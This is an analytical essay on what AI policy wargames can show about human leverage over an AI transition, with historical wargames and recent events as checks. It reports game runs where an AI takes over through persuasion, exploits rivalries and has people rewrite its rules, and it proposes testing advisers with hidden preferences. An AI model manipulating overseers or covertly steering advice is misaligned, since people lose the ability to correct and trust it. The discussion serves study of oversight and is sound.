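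Suppose each important step an AI takes has a 2% chance of causing irreversible harm. If people review its work every five steps, the chance of such harm before the next review is about 10%. If they review it every 50 steps, the chance rises to 64%, and reviewers with the same judgment will usually be too late to prevent it.

People could insist on more frequent reviews, but a rival that didn't would move faster. Drawing on numerous wargames about military planning, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf of the U.S. Army War College (2026) see a significant risk that machines will rush people into decisions.

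Games can also make people react too slowly. Real officials don't wait two years between meetings, and some would be watching while the AI worked. The important number is how many irreversible steps fit between the times when someone with the power to intervene is paying attention, and a game with fixed turns sets that number in advance.

### Players who know what is happening

At the start of each turn, the facilitator tells the players what has changed. Players can normally trust this account, although rivals may have kept secrets. If AI systems did most of the work between turns, a real president would learn what had changed largely from those systems, or from officials who relied on them.

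In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, ran a game that suggests how readily people might accept such a description. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, six players each chose an AI assistant with a particular temperament, then worked together on a geopolitical crisis. They were generally receptive to the assistants' recommendations. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

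Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so probably only four players answered. The assistants also had to improvise about the scenario's fictional countries, so "accurate" may have meant little more than plausible. The game shows only that a few people rarely checked advice when they had nothing to lose. A president's staff might be less trusting, but with hundreds of AI reports to read, they would have less time to check each one.

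Advice can steer people without containing anything false. When a player asked the assistant called the Tactician about Ukraine, it mentioned long-term considerations but directed attention to Ukraine's immediate role. In earlier tests, one small language model kept leaning towards diplomatic negotiation even when that didn't suit its assigned character. A government that chose its model on price might unintentionally get a more conciliatory foreign policy.

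### Orders that somebody carries out

Players usually learn within a turn whether an order has worked, but participants in every run of RAND's Los Angeles exercise questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of robots, vehicles and other connected machines. Smith and colleagues report that the government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, many of which might be foreign. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physically built in, because a compromised machine might ignore a command.

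A government could lose the ability to enforce its orders even if every AI obeyed. For example, a tax office might replace 950 of its 1,000 staff with AI over three turns. A new president who distrusts the system then orders the office to go back to using people. The AI doesn't resist, but hiring and training enough staff would take two years. The government can't go that long without revenue, so the president withdraws the order.

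Decision leverage can fail to capture this kind of loss. A president who could still switch the system off, but only by causing terrible harm, may have as much leverage as before, even though no sensible president would now use it. To detect the loss, a game would have to record the harm each order causes as well as whether it succeeds.

In most AI games, players can't easily become dependent in this way because adopting AI mainly benefits them. If AI systems did the work between turns, each adoption could also make the team's later orders require more resources or be less likely to work.

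### Why the games stay close to the present

Avin and colleagues say that the fast pace of technology in Intelligence Rising reflects their limited ability to run a realistic role-play in the political world of 2050 or 2100. Because dramatic advances happen within a few political terms, the president, China and the companies can stay familiar to players. The designers acknowledge that this assumes fairly rapid progress, on which experts disagree.

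RAND sets its crises only 12 to 18 months ahead. Because AI is improving so quickly, Smith and colleagues wanted to explore what a crisis might look like in the short term. The short time frame also suits players who are serving officials or advise them, since they can draw on what they know about existing agencies.

Both choices are sensible, but they mostly limit the games to the period before institutions have had time to change. The earlier example of an invented industry shows how much smaller a slow process might seem when a game covers only its beginning.

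| Period covered | Years | Human-run firms' share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's longest interval before a crisis | 1.5 | 46% |
| Intelligence Rising, four turns | 8 | 32% |
| Intelligence Rising, six turns | 12 | 24% |
| A generation | 30 | 5% |

A crisis briefing would barely mention a fall from 50% to 46%. Over 12 years the change is large enough to notice, but a facilitator would have to decide to track it, and there might be no player who saw it as their problem. If AI-run firms grew much faster than this, the whole decline might fit inside an ordinary game, but the familiar institutions that make the game playable might then not survive until the last turn.

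### What the games can still show

Wargames can show people losing control while they still make decisions. In the AI Futures Project's games, an AI could in effect take over through persuasion while still fairly early in its development. Once AIs passed a certain level of ability, every important character needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. An AI that followed its published rules could become dangerous after people under its influence rewrote those rules to match its values. The human players still held their seats and gave the orders. The AI's persuasiveness was a judgement made within the game, so these runs can't be used to estimate how likely this is, but they show that the format doesn't always leave people in charge.

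Competition can also leave players with choices they hardly ever use. Avin and colleagues noticed that players in almost all their games kept putting every spare resource into more advanced technology, although any team could have stopped. They did so even when they couldn't say what an advance was worth, and when earlier ones had already proved risky. The game rewarded research, so this is weak evidence about real companies, but it looks a lot like the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

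A defender of the games could also accept that later choices may not matter and argue that early ones decide the outcome. In the invented industry, a law removing the AI-run firms' advantage would hold the human-run firms' share at 45% if passed in year 2, but at 13% if passed in year 20. If real transitions work like this, a game about the next few years covers the period when human choices have the most effect.

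Davidson draws nearly the opposite lesson, that most of the work can wait. Because the problem develops gradually, he expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to have powerful AI to help them respond. Kulveit thinks the institutions expected to respond will by then have less reason to care. They disagree about whether understanding improves faster than the ability to act declines. Suppose people have a 30% chance of designing the right law today and a 60% chance of passing it, so they succeed 18% of the time. If in ten years they have an 80% chance of designing it but only a 20% chance of passing it, they succeed 16% of the time. Small changes to these guesses would make waiting the better choice, and a game that covers only one of the two dates can't help much with the comparison.

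The simplest reply is that people hold these offices today. Presidents can sign orders, and chief executives can delay products. A cast of officials and company chiefs is about right for a crisis next year, and replacing them with impersonal forces would be odd. The objection gets stronger the further ahead a game is set and the more its turns depend on work people no longer do.

### Games in which people can lose control

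Designers could change the rules so that human control can fail but doesn't have to. For example, players could delegate their seats to a language model. An Intelligence Rising team normally gets two policy actions a turn. A team that delegated could get four, but the model would choose them based on the team's written goals. Regaining control would take as many turns as the team had spent delegating, so a team that delegated for the first three turns of a six-turn game would not get control back in time to act.

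The size of the reward would largely determine how many teams accepted. Organisers could offer three, four or six actions in different games to find out how large an advantage it takes before most teams give up control. They could also run a game with 20 small firms in separate seats, each of which gains by automating, to see whether the players restrain one another when nobody represents the industry as a whole.

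RAND could easily add unreliable advice, since it already gives players a list of possible responses from their fictional staffs. In half of the sessions, the list could come from an AI adviser with a hidden preference, such as keeping data centres running, and in the other half from an adviser without one. If groups recommended a shutdown 30% of the time with the biased adviser and 70% with the other, about 25 sessions of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. Girven counted 52 RAND runs in a year, so this seems feasible. The debrief would have to reveal the deception, and officials might then trust RAND's briefings less in later sessions.

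To test the effect of speed, the facilitator could run games in which the AI makes one, five or 20 moves between human turns. If people did as well against 20 moves as against one, pace would matter less than the objection implies, at least under those rules. With four teams' AIs each making 20 moves in a half-hour turn, a human facilitator would have about 22 seconds per ruling, which is too little time to judge the moves properly, so organisers would need simple written rules or a language model to adjudicate.

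Some turns could contain no decision. The facilitator would read out a few figures, such as the share of court rulings that AI had drafted or the number of officials who could still do their jobs without it, and then move on. Players could interrupt and demand a vote, but nobody would invite them to. Organisers would record whether and when anyone did. This would measure whether players notice a gradual loss while they can still reverse it. Ordinary turns can't measure this because the facilitator begins them by asking players to act. The drawback is that these turns would be dull if nobody interrupted, and a two-hour session for ministers has little room for dull turns.

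In all these designs, the designer can still determine the result, only in the opposite direction from the original. If the rules make delegation irresistible and recovery impossible, people will lose control in every game, just as a president wins easily now. Organisers would need to include conditions under which careful players could keep control. It would also help to run some games in which the AI has no goals of its own and follows every instruction faithfully. If people still lost control in those games, the AI's hostility could not be the reason.

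Organisers would then have to decide whether losing control counts as losing the game. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI that is more competent and less selfish than people. If organisers score every handover as a defeat, they assume he is wrong. They could instead record who made the decisions separately from how people fared, so a game could end with the population safe and prosperous but no human player able to change anything.

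## Checking claims about leverage against experiments and events

In the Warsaw game about animal farming, a strike by vegan employees put real pressure on an AI company until the company no longer needed them. Staff at an actual AI company might be able to do the same, but that depends on four things that one game can't establish.

For the conclusion to hold, the strike must have caused the change in the company's behaviour, since its managers might have given way for another reason. Real employees must be able to organise a strike, and real managers and officials must respond roughly as the players did. The facilitator's ruling on how much a strike would hurt the company must also be about right. Someone who gave each of these four conditions an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should be only 41% confident in the conclusion.

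Replaying the game with and without the strike would test whether the strike changed the outcome. Employment law, past disputes and the company's accounts are better evidence on everything else.

### The argument over what games prove

*Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints a debate that its authors held through RAND's internal mail in 1964. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the debate, Cold War crises suited games because the two superpowers mattered far more than anyone else. The organisers could supply every other state's actions themselves. Designers of AI games make a similar assumption when they give seats to two states and a few companies.

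Robert Levine complained that crisis games combined "ersatz history" with "ersatz people", meaning invented events and players who differ from the leaders they represent. According to A Horse of Peas (2007), he also objected that players may come to think the scenario they played is more likely than all the ones they didn't, and that readers may mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion.

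The economist Thomas Schelling answered that a game has at least two groups making decisions, and neither knows all of the other's plans. They can misread, threaten and bargain with each other in ways that one analyst can't reproduce. He compared this to a face hidden in a drawing, where the person who drew it has to show it to somebody else to find out how hard it is to see. In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he added that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

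Schelling's argument is a good defence of games as a way to discover options, and one game is enough to discover one. In the formula for leverage, a newly discovered option joins the set $A_i$, which can raise an actor's leverage but can't lower it. However, leverage is a difference between two probabilities, and the argument doesn't help us estimate either of them.

William Jones defended the scenarios by suggesting that designers start from that day's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably continue. The Cyprus dispute did continue, and Turkey invaded the island ten years later. Jones claimed only that he knew of worse methods, such as refighting the last war. RAND's AGI exercises still use his approach, combining present-day politics with a new technology. The approach is less reliable if the technology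 changes which actors matter.

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, took a position between Levine's and Schelling's. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he calls the knowledge from games "indicative". A game can point to possible causes and effects, but people then have to weigh these against everything else they know.

Rubel gives more weight to outcomes from fixed rules, provided the rules represent reality well. When umpires decide outcomes, they sometimes start from the situation the organisers need next and work backwards to the battles that must have produced it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan but can't show who would win. Intelligence Rising uses both methods, with dice for research and the facilitator's judgement for most policy actions. By Rubel's standard, endings that depended on the facilitator's rulings are weaker evidence.

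He also saw organisers misjudge why players had won. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, players commanding the forces struck first and won a crushing victory. The assessment afterwards praised the computer networks that had let them decide so quickly. But the organisers were playing the national leadership, and the game's directors had pushed that small group into fast, aggressive decisions. A real president might have hesitated for days. The commanders seemed to have a lot of leverage partly because the leadership above them didn't hold them back.

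Running more games doesn't automatically fix such errors. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight each time it came up in another game. The repetition meant little because the same senior experts kept attending and repeating their opinions. Games also have different purposes. Umpires may sink ships deliberately to see how players handle the reports, so those losses aren't evidence about the ships.

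Rubel concludes that several games can give a fuller picture, as long as nobody treats how often something happened as significant. That condition seems too strict for a series with one set of rules and random assignment, but it is good advice for anyone who wants to add up results from Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project's exercise and RAND's.

Perla and McGrady instead defend games for how they change the players. They think a good game gives players a "synthetic experience" that prepares them for real decisions. They cite the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also admit failures, such as a Federal Emergency Management Agency game in July 2004 that did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina thirteen months later.

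One experiment they describe supports Levine's view as much as theirs. Students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or a suspenseful one in which his election seemed uncertain. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to say whether he was the first president, although they knew he was. If a short text can briefly unsettle a familiar fact, an afternoon spent playing out a story could have a much stronger effect on beliefs about the future. That would help a game prepare people for a crisis, but it would also make their convictions afterwards poor evidence of how likely the crisis is.

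Edward Parson's 1996 chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* considers four uses of games. According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), he thought games were best at prompting new ideas, and saw promise in using them to combine technical knowledge with politics and economics. He doubted that they could instruct decision makers about a complex problem, because the designers would have to understand the problem better than the decision makers do, including the factors that matter most in practice. Nobody has seen an AI transition, so that standard is hard to meet in a game meant to teach ministers about one.

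Parson also considered games unsuitable for most experiments, because complex games are very hard to repeat under controlled conditions. Some researchers have since tried to overcome this with much simpler games.

### One scenario with one feature changed

In an experimental wargame, many groups play the same scenario, and the organisers change one feature for some of them. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer designed the International Crisis Wargame this way, as they explain in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021). *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the game's results from 115 teams and 580 players. The players were recruited at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina, and more than half were senior professionals.

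Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power. Its equally strong neighbour, Other State, has taken over a disputed area called Gray Region. In a second, more intense scenario, Other State invades and prepares its nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber "exploit", a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks, and the vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team.

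Teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan for each scenario. Nobody played Other State, and no umpire ruled on whether a plan worked.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team that had only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and many of those players said it had made them more cautious. Many scholars had instead expected vulnerable states to be the most dangerous, because they might fire their weapons before losing control of them. The exploit encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces by other means as well, such as air strikes.

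The percentages imply that only about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit made no difference, and half of the teams had it, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about one in 500. So the exploit very probably mattered. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less certain. It is a difference between about six teams and three, and a gap at least that large in favour of the exploit-only teams would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

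Players also trusted the exploit more than they should have. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, uncertain language, yet players tended to play down the vulnerability and count on the exploit. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. The researchers could not stop players from bringing their own beliefs about technology into the game, and the same is probably true of every AI game that includes a superintelligence.

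This isn't a wargame by Perla's definition, because players' decisions don't affect later events, or by Schelling's, because only one side makes decisions. The researchers accepted these limitations so that they could compare all the teams directly. They measured how a capability changes a cabinet's plan, but leverage also depends on how Other State would respond, which this design can't show.

The game also could not show how much any one office matters, because a team's head of state had no special powers. One group removed its leader for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

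Few wargames come even this close to a controlled experiment. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed lacked adequate measures of statistical significance, adequate allowance for bias or enough runs for comparison.

### Replacing a seat

Organisers could use the same method to test a seat's leverage. In half of the games, a player would make the seat's decisions freely. In the other half, the seat would follow a fixed default policy. A regulator's default might be to enforce existing law and propose nothing new. The effect of having a player there is:

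$$D_i(O)=P(O\mid \text{a player decides for seat } i)-P(O\mid \text{seat } i \text{ follows the default})$$

If a "choice" in the definition of leverage means a plan for the whole game, the size of $D_i$ can't exceed the seat's leverage under those rules. Players' plans can't do better on average than the best available plan, and the default can't do worse than the worst one. A large difference therefore shows that the seat has a lot of leverage, but a small difference can occur even when leverage is high. Since no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment at the end over imminent safety concerns, replacing a deploying team with a card saying "deploy" would have changed almost nothing, even if a delay could have saved everyone. To detect that leverage, the organisers would need a second default that always waits.

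Swapping the player tests whether the outcome depends on who holds the office. The two tests can give different results, as in this invented example of how often a game ends well.

| Seat | Cautious player | Bold player | Fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 45% | 45% | 20% |
| Company chief | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Regulator | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The presidency matters a great deal here, but it makes no difference which of these two people is president. For the company, the choice of chief is what matters. The regulator may have had no power, or both players may have done what the default would do.

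How important a human player looks depends on the default behavior they are compared with. If the default president never did anything, any human player in that role would look important. People who have worked in the real office could write the default by describing what the president's staff would do if the president were ill for a month.

A fixed policy can't negotiate, so a person would have to fill the seat, talk as usual and follow a sealed card when making decisions. The facilitator shouldn't know about the card, because it might affect their rulings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 45% and 20%, organisers would need about 54 games of each kind. With ten players per game, that is about 1,080 people, almost twice as many as played the International Crisis Wargame.

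RAND researchers tried part of this near the end of the Cold War. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game so that they could change key variables and rerun it.

Even a perfect replacement test would show only that a seat matters under the game's rules. Testing whether those rules resemble the world requires real events.

### Two checks from the Cold War

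*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) drew on three gaming experiments at RAND to compare the quality of decisions and the escalation of violence in games with those in real crises. That same year, American officials played a game about the Vietnam War shortly before they expanded it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the SIGMA games on Vietnam during the 1960s. Players in the September 1964 game included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the game, the American side bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but the bombing failed and the war grew. In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed its first ground combat units in the South, but more than three years of bombing did not make Hanoi give up.

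The game correctly indicated that bombing had little leverage over Hanoi, even though Americans were playing the North Vietnamese, but it didn't change the policy. Rubel calls results like this "whispers", findings that are easy to dismiss because they are subtle or unwelcome. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly suggested that the US fleet would need island bases on its way to the Philippines, but the Navy took many years to abandon its plan to sail there directly from Hawaii. Before the battle of Midway, somebody at a Japanese wargame asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their attack on the island. The planners didn't order extra searches in that direction, and the Americans ambushed the Japanese carriers during the battle.

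SIGMA shows that a game can fail to change policy even when the right people play it. Bundy and LeMay were about as senior as players get, but the decision was President Johnson's. The result was also ambiguous. An officer who favoured much heavier bombing, as LeMay did, could conclude that the bombing in the game had been too gradual.

People also remember SIGMA because its warning came true. If 20 games each produced one striking warning with a 10% chance of coming true by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would come true. To find out how well games predict, someone would have to score all the games of the period, including the forgotten ones.

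Reid Pauly's 2018 finding that elite players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games is less vulnerable to this problem because it covers so many games. American leaders used none in the real crises of the same years, including those over Berlin and Cuba. That is consistent with Pauly's finding but tests it only weakly. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 8% of such crises, about the rate in the games, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none in four crises. If they used them in 30%, the chance would still be 24%.

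The players' reasons for holding back may be easier to check than how often they held back. President Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings during the Cuban missile crisis, so researchers can compare his advisers' worries with those of Pauly's players.

Pauly's findings also qualify Rubel's warning that players take more risks than they would in reality. Rubel's example is players who left ships carrying landing forces in exposed positions, but people who are careless with imaginary ships might still be very careful about nuclear war. Likewise, an AI game could realistically show whether a president would attack a data centre but misrepresent how readily a company would spend its money.

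### OpenAI's staff and its board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed it too. Less than a week after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors had left the board.

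The board had full authority to dismiss Altman and the staff had no formal say, so the episode is a clear case of authority without much leverage. The staff's leverage is harder to judge, because investors were also pressing for his return and the staff's threat to leave would have been less convincing without Microsoft's offer. The staff very probably helped to reverse the decision, but we can't tell whether the investors would have succeeded without them.

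Most AI games had no seat for employees, and Intelligence Rising represents researchers only as points of talent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the race to accumulate researchers, data and computing power among their 12 recurring patterns. The designers had therefore identified the scarce resource that made the OpenAI employees' threat credible, but their rules gave researchers no way to act together. None of the 12 patterns is about staff defying their managers, although the last games took place eight months after the OpenAI crisis.

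The designers could draw on a precedent from 2018, the year they first developed the game. Thousands of Google employees protested that year against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The strike in the Warsaw game can't count as a forecast of the 2023 OpenAI crisis either, because the organisers ran that game in 2025.

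### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the games, American companies usually ended up in a bloc with their own government. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, was fighting its government in court. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

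In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

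Whether this contradicts the games depends on what "siding with the state" means. If it means accepting the government's terms, Anthropic clearly didn't. If it means not joining a rival state, the dispute fits the pattern, because the company was arguing with the US government, not helping China's. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say only that blocs "typically" form this way. If each of five leading American companies independently had an 80% chance of accepting its government's terms, there would be a 67% chance that at least one refused.

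Another of their patterns is closer to what happened. They report frequent tension between American companies and American leaders over autonomous weapons, one of the two uses in dispute. But in the games, the two sides reached agreements over policy or resources. A player playing the president has only a few turns and needs the company's AI to win the race, so a quick deal is attractive. A real administration can turn to other suppliers, and may want to show them what happens to a company that refuses.

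Other suppliers also limit what Anthropic can achieve. Refusing could give it a lot of leverage over whether the military uses Claude in autonomous weapons, but if a competitor sells a similar model without conditions, Anthropic has little leverage over whether the military builds such weapons at all.

Judges decided each stage of the case, but nobody plays a judge in these games. The extra dice rolls that Intelligence Rising requires for an American nationalisation can represent the chance that a court blocks the government, but not two courts reaching opposite conclusions under different laws, or months in which neither side knows which rules will apply.

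### Which matches came first

A match between a pattern in a game and a real event is much more convincing if somebody recorded the pattern first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their patterns from games that ended in July 2024, so those patterns can count as forecasts of a dispute in 2026.

| Claim | Recorded before the event? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American companies and leaders clash over autonomous weapons | Yes | Correct in 2026 |
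| They settle such clashes by agreement | Yes | Wrong as of mid-November 2026 |
| American companies side with their own government | Yes | Right or wrong, depending on the definition |
| AI company staff can help to overturn a board's decision | No | It happened in 2023, and only hindsight connects it to the games |
| Staff lose their bargaining power once AI can replace them | Yes, in the Warsaw game | No clear test yet |

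The correct forecast of a clash is less impressive because the dispute over Project Maven had already shown that military AI could divide an American company, so someone who had never played a game could have predicted another one. The prediction that the two sides would settle was riskier, and so far it has been wrong.

Organisers could make later comparisons fairer by publishing dated forecasts after each series of games, along with the events that would count against them. For the bloc pattern, they might say it fails if a leading American company fights its government in court for more than six months over military use. The Warsaw claim about staff would need a similar rule. Researchers could record each organised staff protest at a large AI company, how much of the protesters' work AI could already do, and whether management gave way. If protests kept succeeding as AI took over more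 of the work, that would be evidence against the claim.
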